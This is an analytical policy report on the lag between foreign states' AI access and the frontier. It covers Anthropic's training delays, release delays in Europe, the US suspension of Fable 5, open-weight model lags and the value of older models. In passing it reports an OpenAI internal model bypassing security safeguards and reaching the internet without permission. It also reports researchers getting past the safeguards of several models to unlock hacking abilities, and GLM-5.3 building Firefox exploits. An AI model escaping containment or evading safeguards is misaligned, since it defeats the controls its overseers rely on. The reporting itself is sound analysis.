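Amodei described several other delays in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Johnson describes this as a delay to the model's public release, but Amodei's essay describes it as a delay to pretraining. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, though Amodei doesn't say which model or for how long. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

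*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made a similar move in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and might extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January.

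In a paragraph reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland added that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly.

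The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. Its researchers can keep testing ideas and improving their methods during those six weeks, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than a November run would have. Customers may well wait six weeks longer for the model, but the field loses less than six weeks of progress.

The 14-day wait probably matters more, although it looks smaller. Lifland's projections cover both that wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would like the law to require. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates AI speeding up its own development, to estimate how long the waits would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

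| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The effect can exceed the wait itself because each model helps to build the next, so a wait after every model slows the whole chain. The slowdown is limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures come from the same simulation, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, and the 60-to-90-day row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

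Opinions of the 14-day commitment differ accordingly. Lifland called it non-negligible and useful practice for longer waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found it inadequate almost beyond words.

On these estimates, a day of delay postpones capability by between about an hour and a half (two to three days over six weeks) and more than two and a half days (37 days from a 14-day wait). Someone negotiating an access agreement would therefore have to ask exactly which work has stopped. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that a six-week pretraining delay would bring a recipient six months behind the internal frontier a few days closer to it, rather than six weeks.

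If the agreement defines the frontier as one supplier's best model, a delay at that supplier holds the frontier still for a while. If it uses the best model from any developer, other companies keep moving the frontier during the delay.

### From American customers to foreign ones

New models have usually gone on general sale in Europe at the same time as in the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI paper, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the American launches, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

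Access has been even better for the models that matter most for a guarantee, those that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. Britain never had to wait for one of these. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus without offering its web app there. European developers could still use the model through the API from the first day. The delay would therefore not have counted under an agreement that guaranteed API access, even though an official who wanted to use the app would have had to wait.

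Regulation seems to account for most of the delays. The researchers traced causes for 68 cases and tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 of them. In nine others, the cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The 68 cases roughly match the sum of the EU's 11% and the UK's 7%, so a model that a company kept from both markets probably counts twice. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data, and models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, though its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period.

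There is some reason for caution about the 56, because public explanations for a late launch often come from the company itself, and a company that dislikes a rule has a motive to blame it. Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. If the attribution is broadly right, though, an access agreement needs a clause for delays caused by the recipient's own laws. Without one, a supplier could exceed the maximum lag and breach the agreement because the recipient's own regulator was still asking questions.

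The percentages also describe two large, rich markets where American companies badly want to sell, so they don't show how long a smaller or poorer state would wait. They give every release equal weight, whether it is a minor image model or a flagship.

Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no publicly released model that either market had to wait for. They did find models that went only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. These don't count as European delays because most Americans couldn't use them either. The researchers suggested that American national security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

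### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement cut off every foreign user, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to press accounts that Mayer Brown summarises, an American company had told officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities.

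Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. American customers lost Fable 5 for as long as foreign ones did.

The government let users back in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored that model for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Sobhan reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

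The legal reasoning in the letter matters more for a guarantee than the 19 days do. The government treated use of a model through an API as an export. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to create the power that the government assumed it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. If the government's reading stands, an American company can't give a binding promise of access on its own, since one letter could make it illegal to keep the promise. A recipient would need the American government to sign as well, and would want the agreement to specify when the government may suspend access and for how long.

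A lag would have reduced the letter's effect. A state with a right to three-month-old models would have been using one from March, and the letter applied only to the two newest models. But the government's theory doesn't depend on a model's age, so a later letter could cover older ones.

European lawmakers called Washington's power to turn off models a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build its own AI. RUSI saw the suspension as adding to an existing push. The European Commission had just announced a technological sovereignty package, and a group of British companies had said they would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such plans lead to real independence. Even so, a government that has just watched another government turn off a supplier's model will want more in return for giving up its own programme.

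### Britain's early access for testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before their release. This gives Britain a view of the internal frontier that most foreign states lack. At some point in 2026, the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The report gives no date for the original request, so the length of the interruption and the number of models Britain missed are unknown.

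The institute's testers look for risks that the developers would want to know about, and Britain is one of America's closest allies. Early access for testing is therefore about as easy to justify as any sharing a supplier's government is likely to consider. Washington still stopped that access for a time with a request, without a law or licence. A recipient that wanted to measure its lag from the internal frontier would need the same kind of access, and would probably have a weaker claim to it.

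## How far behind are open-weight models?

A state can download an open-weight model without signing anything or giving up its own programme. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other advantages: the state can run the model privately, without sending data to the developer, and nobody can later change or withdraw its copy. Foreign users of Fable 5 had no such protection when Washington cut them off in June 2026. Within days, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, promising "no regional limits" in the model card, as quoted by SemiAnalysis.

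### General ability

Epoch AI has measured this gap twice with its capabilities index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For January to May 2026, it found a slightly larger gap of four months and 8 points, though the 90% interval for the points runs from 7 to 11. This increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, since the first figure averages almost three years and the second only five months. By 1 September, the gap had fallen to five points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but it took that number from Epoch's index.

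The newest figures are from 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model, 93 days behind the frontier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that refuses to run Chinese models faces a lag of nearly six months instead of three. Fable 5.2 didn't change Kimi's lag in days, but it put the frontier 31 points above Kimi (368 against 337), more than twice the 14-point gap between Kimi and Ergo.

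Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era. In the current era, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5, it was 4.8 months. But that trend rests on only three data points, and closed models have usually improved further by the time an open model matches the era's first one. Dborin averaged 18 benchmarks and found that the lag has stayed flat.

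Mozilla's fit to METR's time horizons shows open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Horizons are doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models, and if both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But in November METR estimated that frontier horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate the gap would slowly widen. Forecasts of parity therefore depend heavily on which few months of closed-model progress they use.

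### Public tests and private ones

The largest estimates come from tests whose questions developers can't see. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold score and an open model crossing it. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart, which gave about 110 intervals. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

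Developers of open models may be training on tasks that closely resemble the public tests, or failing to filter test questions out of their training data. Either would raise a model's public scores more than its performance elsewhere. If this is happening, the gap on private tests is the better guide to what a ministry would notice, and the gap in real work could be even larger.

Two problems with the private tests exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of the supposedly private tests. The true gap is probably somewhat less than eight to ten months, but probably more than the three or four months estimated from public benchmarks.

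Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, shows how far a developer's own results can differ from other measurements. scaling01 observed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the published scores, taken at face value, put it level with American models launched only 7 to 49 days earlier. On Raschka's index, it was 95 days behind when the weights came out. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it, which a state doesn't get by downloading weights.

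### Hacking skills

In its July analysis, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Its overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

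The lag in hacking can be shorter or longer than the lag in general ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by about six months in general ability and a little over four in hacking. By October, the hacking lag was the longer of the two, at six to seven months according to Barry.

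A jump at the frontier probably explains part of the difference. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months didn't predict whether open models would repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that open models still hadn't done so by July. On a simulated network that requires 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The agencies also tested whether models could turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The best American models managed to run any code they chose in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

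Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability and efficiency over long operations, and less to basic security knowledge. Scores for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fit that account. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on a test of detecting vulnerabilities, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On building attacks from vulnerabilities, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. A state that wants to find holes in its own software might therefore see almost no lag, while one interested in long autonomous operations would see a large one.

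### The United States and China

Epoch AI also finds that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. This comparison includes API-only Chinese models and leaves out open-weight models from American companies. It still overlaps with the open-weight comparison, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's API-only Qwen3-Max scored 145.28, and Alibaba's best open model scored 145.26.

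The seven-month lag seems inconsistent with the three-month lag that Epoch found for open-weight models over much the same years. American open models account for part of the difference. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when it was released in 2024. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 was released.

The scoring of ties accounts for more of the difference. The comparison between countries counts a Chinese model as level with an American one only if it scores within one point of it. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models were about 1.5 points below o3, an American model from April, so they counted as about eight months behind. Epoch's rule for open-weight models in 2026 would probably have scored this as a tie, because the uncertainty in each score was larger than 1.5 points.

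To work out what each side would want from a deal, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the United States will keep its average lead of about seven months. That lead has ranged from 4 to 14 months, so the average is a shaky basis for terms meant to last years.

| Estimate | Period or date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed, general ability | 3 months |
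| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed, general ability | 4 months, or 6 with a strict rule for ties |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Open and closed, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Open and closed, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed, time horizons | 4.4 months |
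| Barry | October 2026 | Open and closed, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Open and closed, general ability | 3 months, or 6 for American open models |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American, general ability | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

### Counting from the internal frontier

All of these estimates leave out models that developers have kept entirely to themselves. GLM-5.3 shows how much an estimate depends on its starting point. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, which puts their release around 28 August.

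If the two models are comparable, the open one trailed Mythos Preview by 185 days, counting from when Anthropic's staff began using it, or 143 days, counting from when the first partners got it. It arrived 80 days after ordinary customers could buy Fable 5, a newer model with its hacking abilities restricted. The lag between these two developers is therefore under three months if measured from public sale, or about six if measured from first internal use. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in tighter rules for open models, which is a reason for some caution about its judgement that the models are comparable.

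According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 went on sale. Adding those 114 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's current lag of 93 days would put Kimi about seven months behind the internal frontier. This is a rough guess because it relies on an assumed date for an older model.

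### What could widen or close the gap

Closed developers have an advantage in computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Less computing power means fewer experiments as well as smaller training runs. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers also prefer Western chips when they can get them, because the software for domestic chips is buggy and poorly documented. The gap could therefore widen if export controls tighten, or narrow if Chinese chips improve.

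So far the shortage hasn't stopped open models from improving quickly. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier, and that Z.ai credits all the gains to post-training, the later and usually cheaper stages of training. Distillation may also have helped. The Decoder links Kimi K3's uneven hacking results to an American official's accusation that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model.

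Regulation could widen or narrow the gap. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The American government's voluntary pre-release review, which can delay a closed model for 30 days, doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that continues, the measured gap could shrink by up to a month even if no open model improves.

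The bigger uncertainty is whether developers will keep publishing their weights. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, but Epoch's data lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and sells others only as a service. Z.ai's two-week delay was for safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and a developer that delays one model might withhold a more dangerous one altogether. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills this strong, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Some developers are moving toward openness, and Mozilla counts a major American laboratory that returned to open weights during the summer.

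A state can keep the models it has downloaded, but it has no claim to the next one. If every developer had stopped publishing open weights on 3 December 2026 and closed models kept improving, the lag would grow from three months to fifteen in a year. Based on METR's November estimate of the pace of progress, the frontier's time horizon would then be about 18 times as long as the best open model's.

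### What a state needs to run one

The published lag applies only if a state can run the best open model, which takes a lot of hardware. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy would need 15 data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed for users' work. Serving a whole civil service would take many copies. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the memory the model needs, usually with some loss of quality.

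A state without such machines could use a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year. For a state with only ordinary computers, the lag may therefore be closer to twelve months than to three or four.

A ministry could also pay someone else to run the model, which can be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But a ministry that buys GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API sends its data to a foreign company that can cut off its access, so it loses most of the advantages of downloading the model.

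A domestic cloud company could host the model instead, if the licence allows it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets an organisation run the model internally, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. A government could therefore use Kimi K3 in its own offices, but its national cloud provider might have to negotiate with Moonshot, a Chinese company, before offering the model to local firms.

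Open-weight models are easier to obtain than the engineers needed to run them. Engineers have to configure the model, connect it to the ministry's records, watch for misuse and notice when it performs worse than it should. Even specialised hosting companies sometimes misconfigure models, and the resulting loss of quality can be hard to detect. A state without such engineers may run the best open model and get the results of a much older one.

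## How fast does older access lose value?

The same AI model weights give answers of the same quality in December as they did in January. Older access loses value only because the recipient misses out on a newer model, or because a rival has one. How much value it loses depends mostly on what the recipient uses the model for.

### Absolute and relative uses

In an absolute use, the benefit depends only on how good the model is. A tutor that explains fractions well helps a pupil just as much after a better tutor appears in another country, and the same is true of a model that helps a nurse spot a dangerous combination of drugs. In a relative use, the benefit depends on how the model compares with rivals' models. This applies to an exporter bidding against foreign firms and to a team defending a power grid against hackers.

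For an absolute use, let B(t) be the monthly benefit from the best model at the reference frontier on date t. With a lag of L months, the recipient gets:

V = B(t − L)

Suppose the frontier model gives a country's schools $10 million of benefit a month, and a new model released on 1 January would raise this to $12 million. With a six-month lag, the schools miss out on the extra $2 million a month until 1 July, which costs them $12 million in total. If an equally large improvement arrives every year, the lag costs them $12 million every year. If the supplier stops delivering new models, the schools keep the benefit they already have.

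For a relative use, imagine a market that a domestic firm shares with one foreign rival, which always has the frontier model. With equal models, each firm wins half the customers. The domestic firm's odds then halve with every h months of lag. If the market is worth M a month, the domestic firm earns:

V = M / (1 + 2^(L/h))

In an illustrative market of $100 million a month with an h of three months, the firm earns $50 million a month with no lag and $20 million with a six-month lag. It loses $30 million a month, or $360 million a year, for as long as the lag lasts. If the supplier stops delivering new models when the firm is already six months behind, the firm's income falls to about $1.5 million a month within a year.

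The result is very sensitive to h. If the odds take twelve months to halve, the same six-month lag costs less than $9 million a month. A criminal who relies on open-weight models is also behind the frontier, so L should be the defender's lag minus the criminal's. A defender with newer access than the criminal has the advantage.

### How much more the newer models can do

The Remote Labor Index gives a sense of how quickly B(t) can rise. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

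A recipient with a thirteen-month lag would therefore have had a model that failed about 94% of the projects the frontier model could do, assuming the frontier model could do everything the older one could. A recipient with a much shorter lag would also have missed most of these projects. Claude Fable 5, which had gone on sale five months earlier, scored 15.8%, so a recipient still using it would have missed about 62% of them. With GPT-5.5, from late April, the recipient would have missed about 85%.

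Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent in the July 2026 results had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and that a second agent criticised its work before submission. A recipient could build much of this around an older model and recover some of the loss. The set-up doesn't explain the whole rise, though. Under broadly the same conditions in July, Fable 5 did two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, although its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for GPT-5.5.

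Time horizons would have been a poor guide to this loss. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. The models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long ones in minutes.

How much a recipient loses by using an older model also depends on the kind of work. In Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the Remote Labor Index score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, while the score on a test of operating a computer rose only from 83.5% to 89.3%. A recipient loses most when frontier models have just become able to do a task, and little when its older model already succeeds most of the time. A task can move quickly from the first situation to the second. On a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, Epoch AI saw scores rise from 28% to 80%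 in ten months.

### Days and weeks in security

Software makers often publish a security fix before they deliver it to users. Anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong and attack users who don't have the fix yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI study, tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser. The model was asked to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

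GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. Including preparation, the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work. They spent about as much on Google Chrome, but those attacks failed.

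Barry estimates that GLM-5.3's hacking skills were six to seven months behind the frontier. A defender whose access trailed the frontier by nine months would therefore have had a weaker model than anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3. The developer's safeguards would not have stopped many of these people, since Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique.

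A newer model would have helped some defenders more than others. An office that merely uses Firefox stays exposed until the fix arrives, whatever AI it has. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but an attacker who needs two days can still attack before the next update. Installing updates the day they arrive would probably help that office more than cutting its model lag from six months to three.

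People who write and audit software have more to gain from a newer model. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A defender with a stronger model might have found that flaw first, which is the argument for giving defenders early access. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

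### What customers pay for older models

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball gave no figures, but if he is right, a supplier gives up much less by sharing a six-month-old model than a new one.

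Sales data support the claim that older access loses value quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to models from many developers. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and had about 4% of its original share left a year later. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

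The speed varied widely between uses:

| Use | Time for a frontier model's share of use to halve |
|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 14 weeks |
| Science | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 19 weeks |
| Legal work | 22 weeks |
| Health | 38 weeks |
| Translation | No decline measured |

Zhang and colleagues also estimate that an ability advantage of one standard deviation, on their scale, multiplies a model's market share by about fifteen. In most uses, the average ability of paid models rises by roughly that much in a year, so if a model doesn't improve, its odds of being chosen halve about every three months. That matches the h of three months in the example above, but it applies to companies that sell AI. A furniture company that designs its products with an older model would probably lose customers much more slowly.

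An old model can also remain useful while its share falls. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, and among models still on sale at the end of that year, the median one earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter's revenue grew unusually fast. If it had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the median model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. Ball's prediction about margins doesn't show up in list prices, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead lose customers to newer models.

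OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, but many other users take longer to switch. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replaced models that developers had shut down. Among 85 projects that had done this at least twice, 73% of the replacements came after the old model had stopped working, and the figure was no lower the second time. Some of these projects may have had few users or nobody maintaining them, so a hospital or a bank would presumably act sooner.

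Customers also keep using older open-weight models that remain available. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found continuing demand for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 after the company had released newer versions. A plausible reason is that customers have already tested the old models and tuned their instructions and costs around them. The data are a snapshot, though, so they can't show how long people wait before switching. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage covering 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments by which developers measure and bill AI use), also identifies groups of users who stay with a model for a long time.

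Companies' retirement schedules also matter for an agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a model after a median of sixteen months. A supplier that promised access with a two-year lag would usually have to keep running a model it had withdrawn from everyone else.

### What the same ability costs a year later

Falling prices also reduce the value of a guarantee, because the recipient could soon buy the same ability cheaply from someone else. Researchers disagree about how fast prices fall. The table starts from an ability that costs $100 today.

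| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought* | 13-fold | $8 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress* | 5-fold to 10-fold | $10 to $20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 71% | $29 |
| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | About 40% | $60 |

Much of the range comes from differences in method. Roodman and Gundlach et al. track the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score, which is what a careful buyer with one well-defined task would look for. Zhu estimates how list prices changed across the whole market at constant quality, and found no fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish a fall in the price of a completed task, partly because the data on each model's token use came from a single measurement. For a government buying AI for many different jobs, Zhu's slower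 rate is probably safer to plan with.

Zhu and Zhang and colleagues agree that the savings come from new models, while existing ones keep roughly the same price. A guarantee that names a particular model at its list price could therefore become a bad deal within a year, as newer models offer the same ability for less. The recipient would do better with a right to a given level of ability at its current market price.

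### Are good-enough models enough?

Many buyers already choose models below the frontier. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) reports that about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter go to models that cost under $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models that cost $5 or more. In a June 2026 research note, Deutsche Bank compared the premium for frontier models to the price of a luxury handbag, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“前沿模型”溢价类似“奢侈品包包”* (2026). Claude Fable 5 cost about 65 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the bank thought the cheaper model did about 90% of everyday tasks nearly as well.

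Developers have begun to sell to these customers. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) describes AI companies competing more on cost. Anthropic recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday coding and office work.

Token counts understate how much the expensive models matter, because buyers spend much more on each token. Suppose the cheap models in Selland's data cost an average of 30 cents per million input tokens and the expensive ones cost $8, Fable 5.2's current price. The expensive 3.3% of tokens would then bring in slightly more money than the cheap 80%. A cheap model may be new, so these figures are better evidence of how much ability people need than of how old a model they would accept.

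In *Import Imperatives*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues instead that competition will make many countries need the best AI. Firms with weaker models could lose business to better-equipped rivals, as high-frequency traders already do when their connections are a few microseconds slower. Governments could struggle to handle large numbers of AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings, and attackers would have nearly the best models through theft or open weights. Leicht claims only that there is a decent chance some important uses will need frontier models.

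Leicht's trading example is extreme because the fastest trader takes the whole profit from a trade. A builder with slightly worse software still wins some bids. The argument about governments also seems to depend on the type of work. A ministry that has to read ten times as many routine filings mainly needs a lot of cheap, reliable AI, but a weaker model could hurt its lawyers in a major court case.

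Leicht and Deutsche Bank disagree less than they appear to, because the bank is counting tasks and Leicht is concerned with the few that decide who wins. The bank accepts that frontier models are clearly better at the hardest reasoning and at long, independent work. If 10% of a firm's tasks determine whether it wins a contract, it can do the other 90% as well as its rivals and still lose. The OpenRouter data suggest this is most likely in programming, where Zhang and colleagues find that demand is most sensitive to model ability. Leicht's concern therefore applies more to a country that exports software than to one that exports copper.

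Falling prices don't help a state that needs the newest model. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that they will make this year's best model cheap next year, but not next year's best model. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Even with a short lag, a recipient might not be able to afford enough use of the model to keep up with its rivals.

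### States that have deployed little

A lag matters less to a state that takes a long time to deploy any model. Suppose a health ministry needs twelve months to test and approve a model for clinical advice. With a six-month lag, its doctors start using the model eighteen months after release. Cutting the lag to three months reduces this to fifteen, but a faster approval process could save more time. By eighteen months, the typical developer would already have retired the model, so the ministry would also need the supplier to promise to keep it running.

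Some preparation has to happen only once, so a ministry can digitise its records, train its staff and settle its purchasing rules with whatever model it has, then switch to a better one later. If it won't open its first AI tutoring service until 2028, a lag in 2027 does that service no harm. The lag starts to matter when the service opens, so a state that accepts a long lag because it hasn't deployed anything yet may regret the terms a few years into the agreement.

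Slow adoption gives no such relief in security. Officials in a state that has never deployed an AI model still use web browsers, and an attacker with $1,000 and an open-weight model can target those browsers whether or not the government has adopted AI.

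## Should a supplier withhold by time or by capability?

A supplier can withhold the whole model for a while, or withhold some of its abilities and deliver the rest at once. A delay withholds help with lesson plans as well as cyberattacks, and the recipient gets everything when it ends. A capability ceiling withholds only the abilities that somebody judges dangerous, such as advanced hacking or work on viruses, for as long as that judgement stands.

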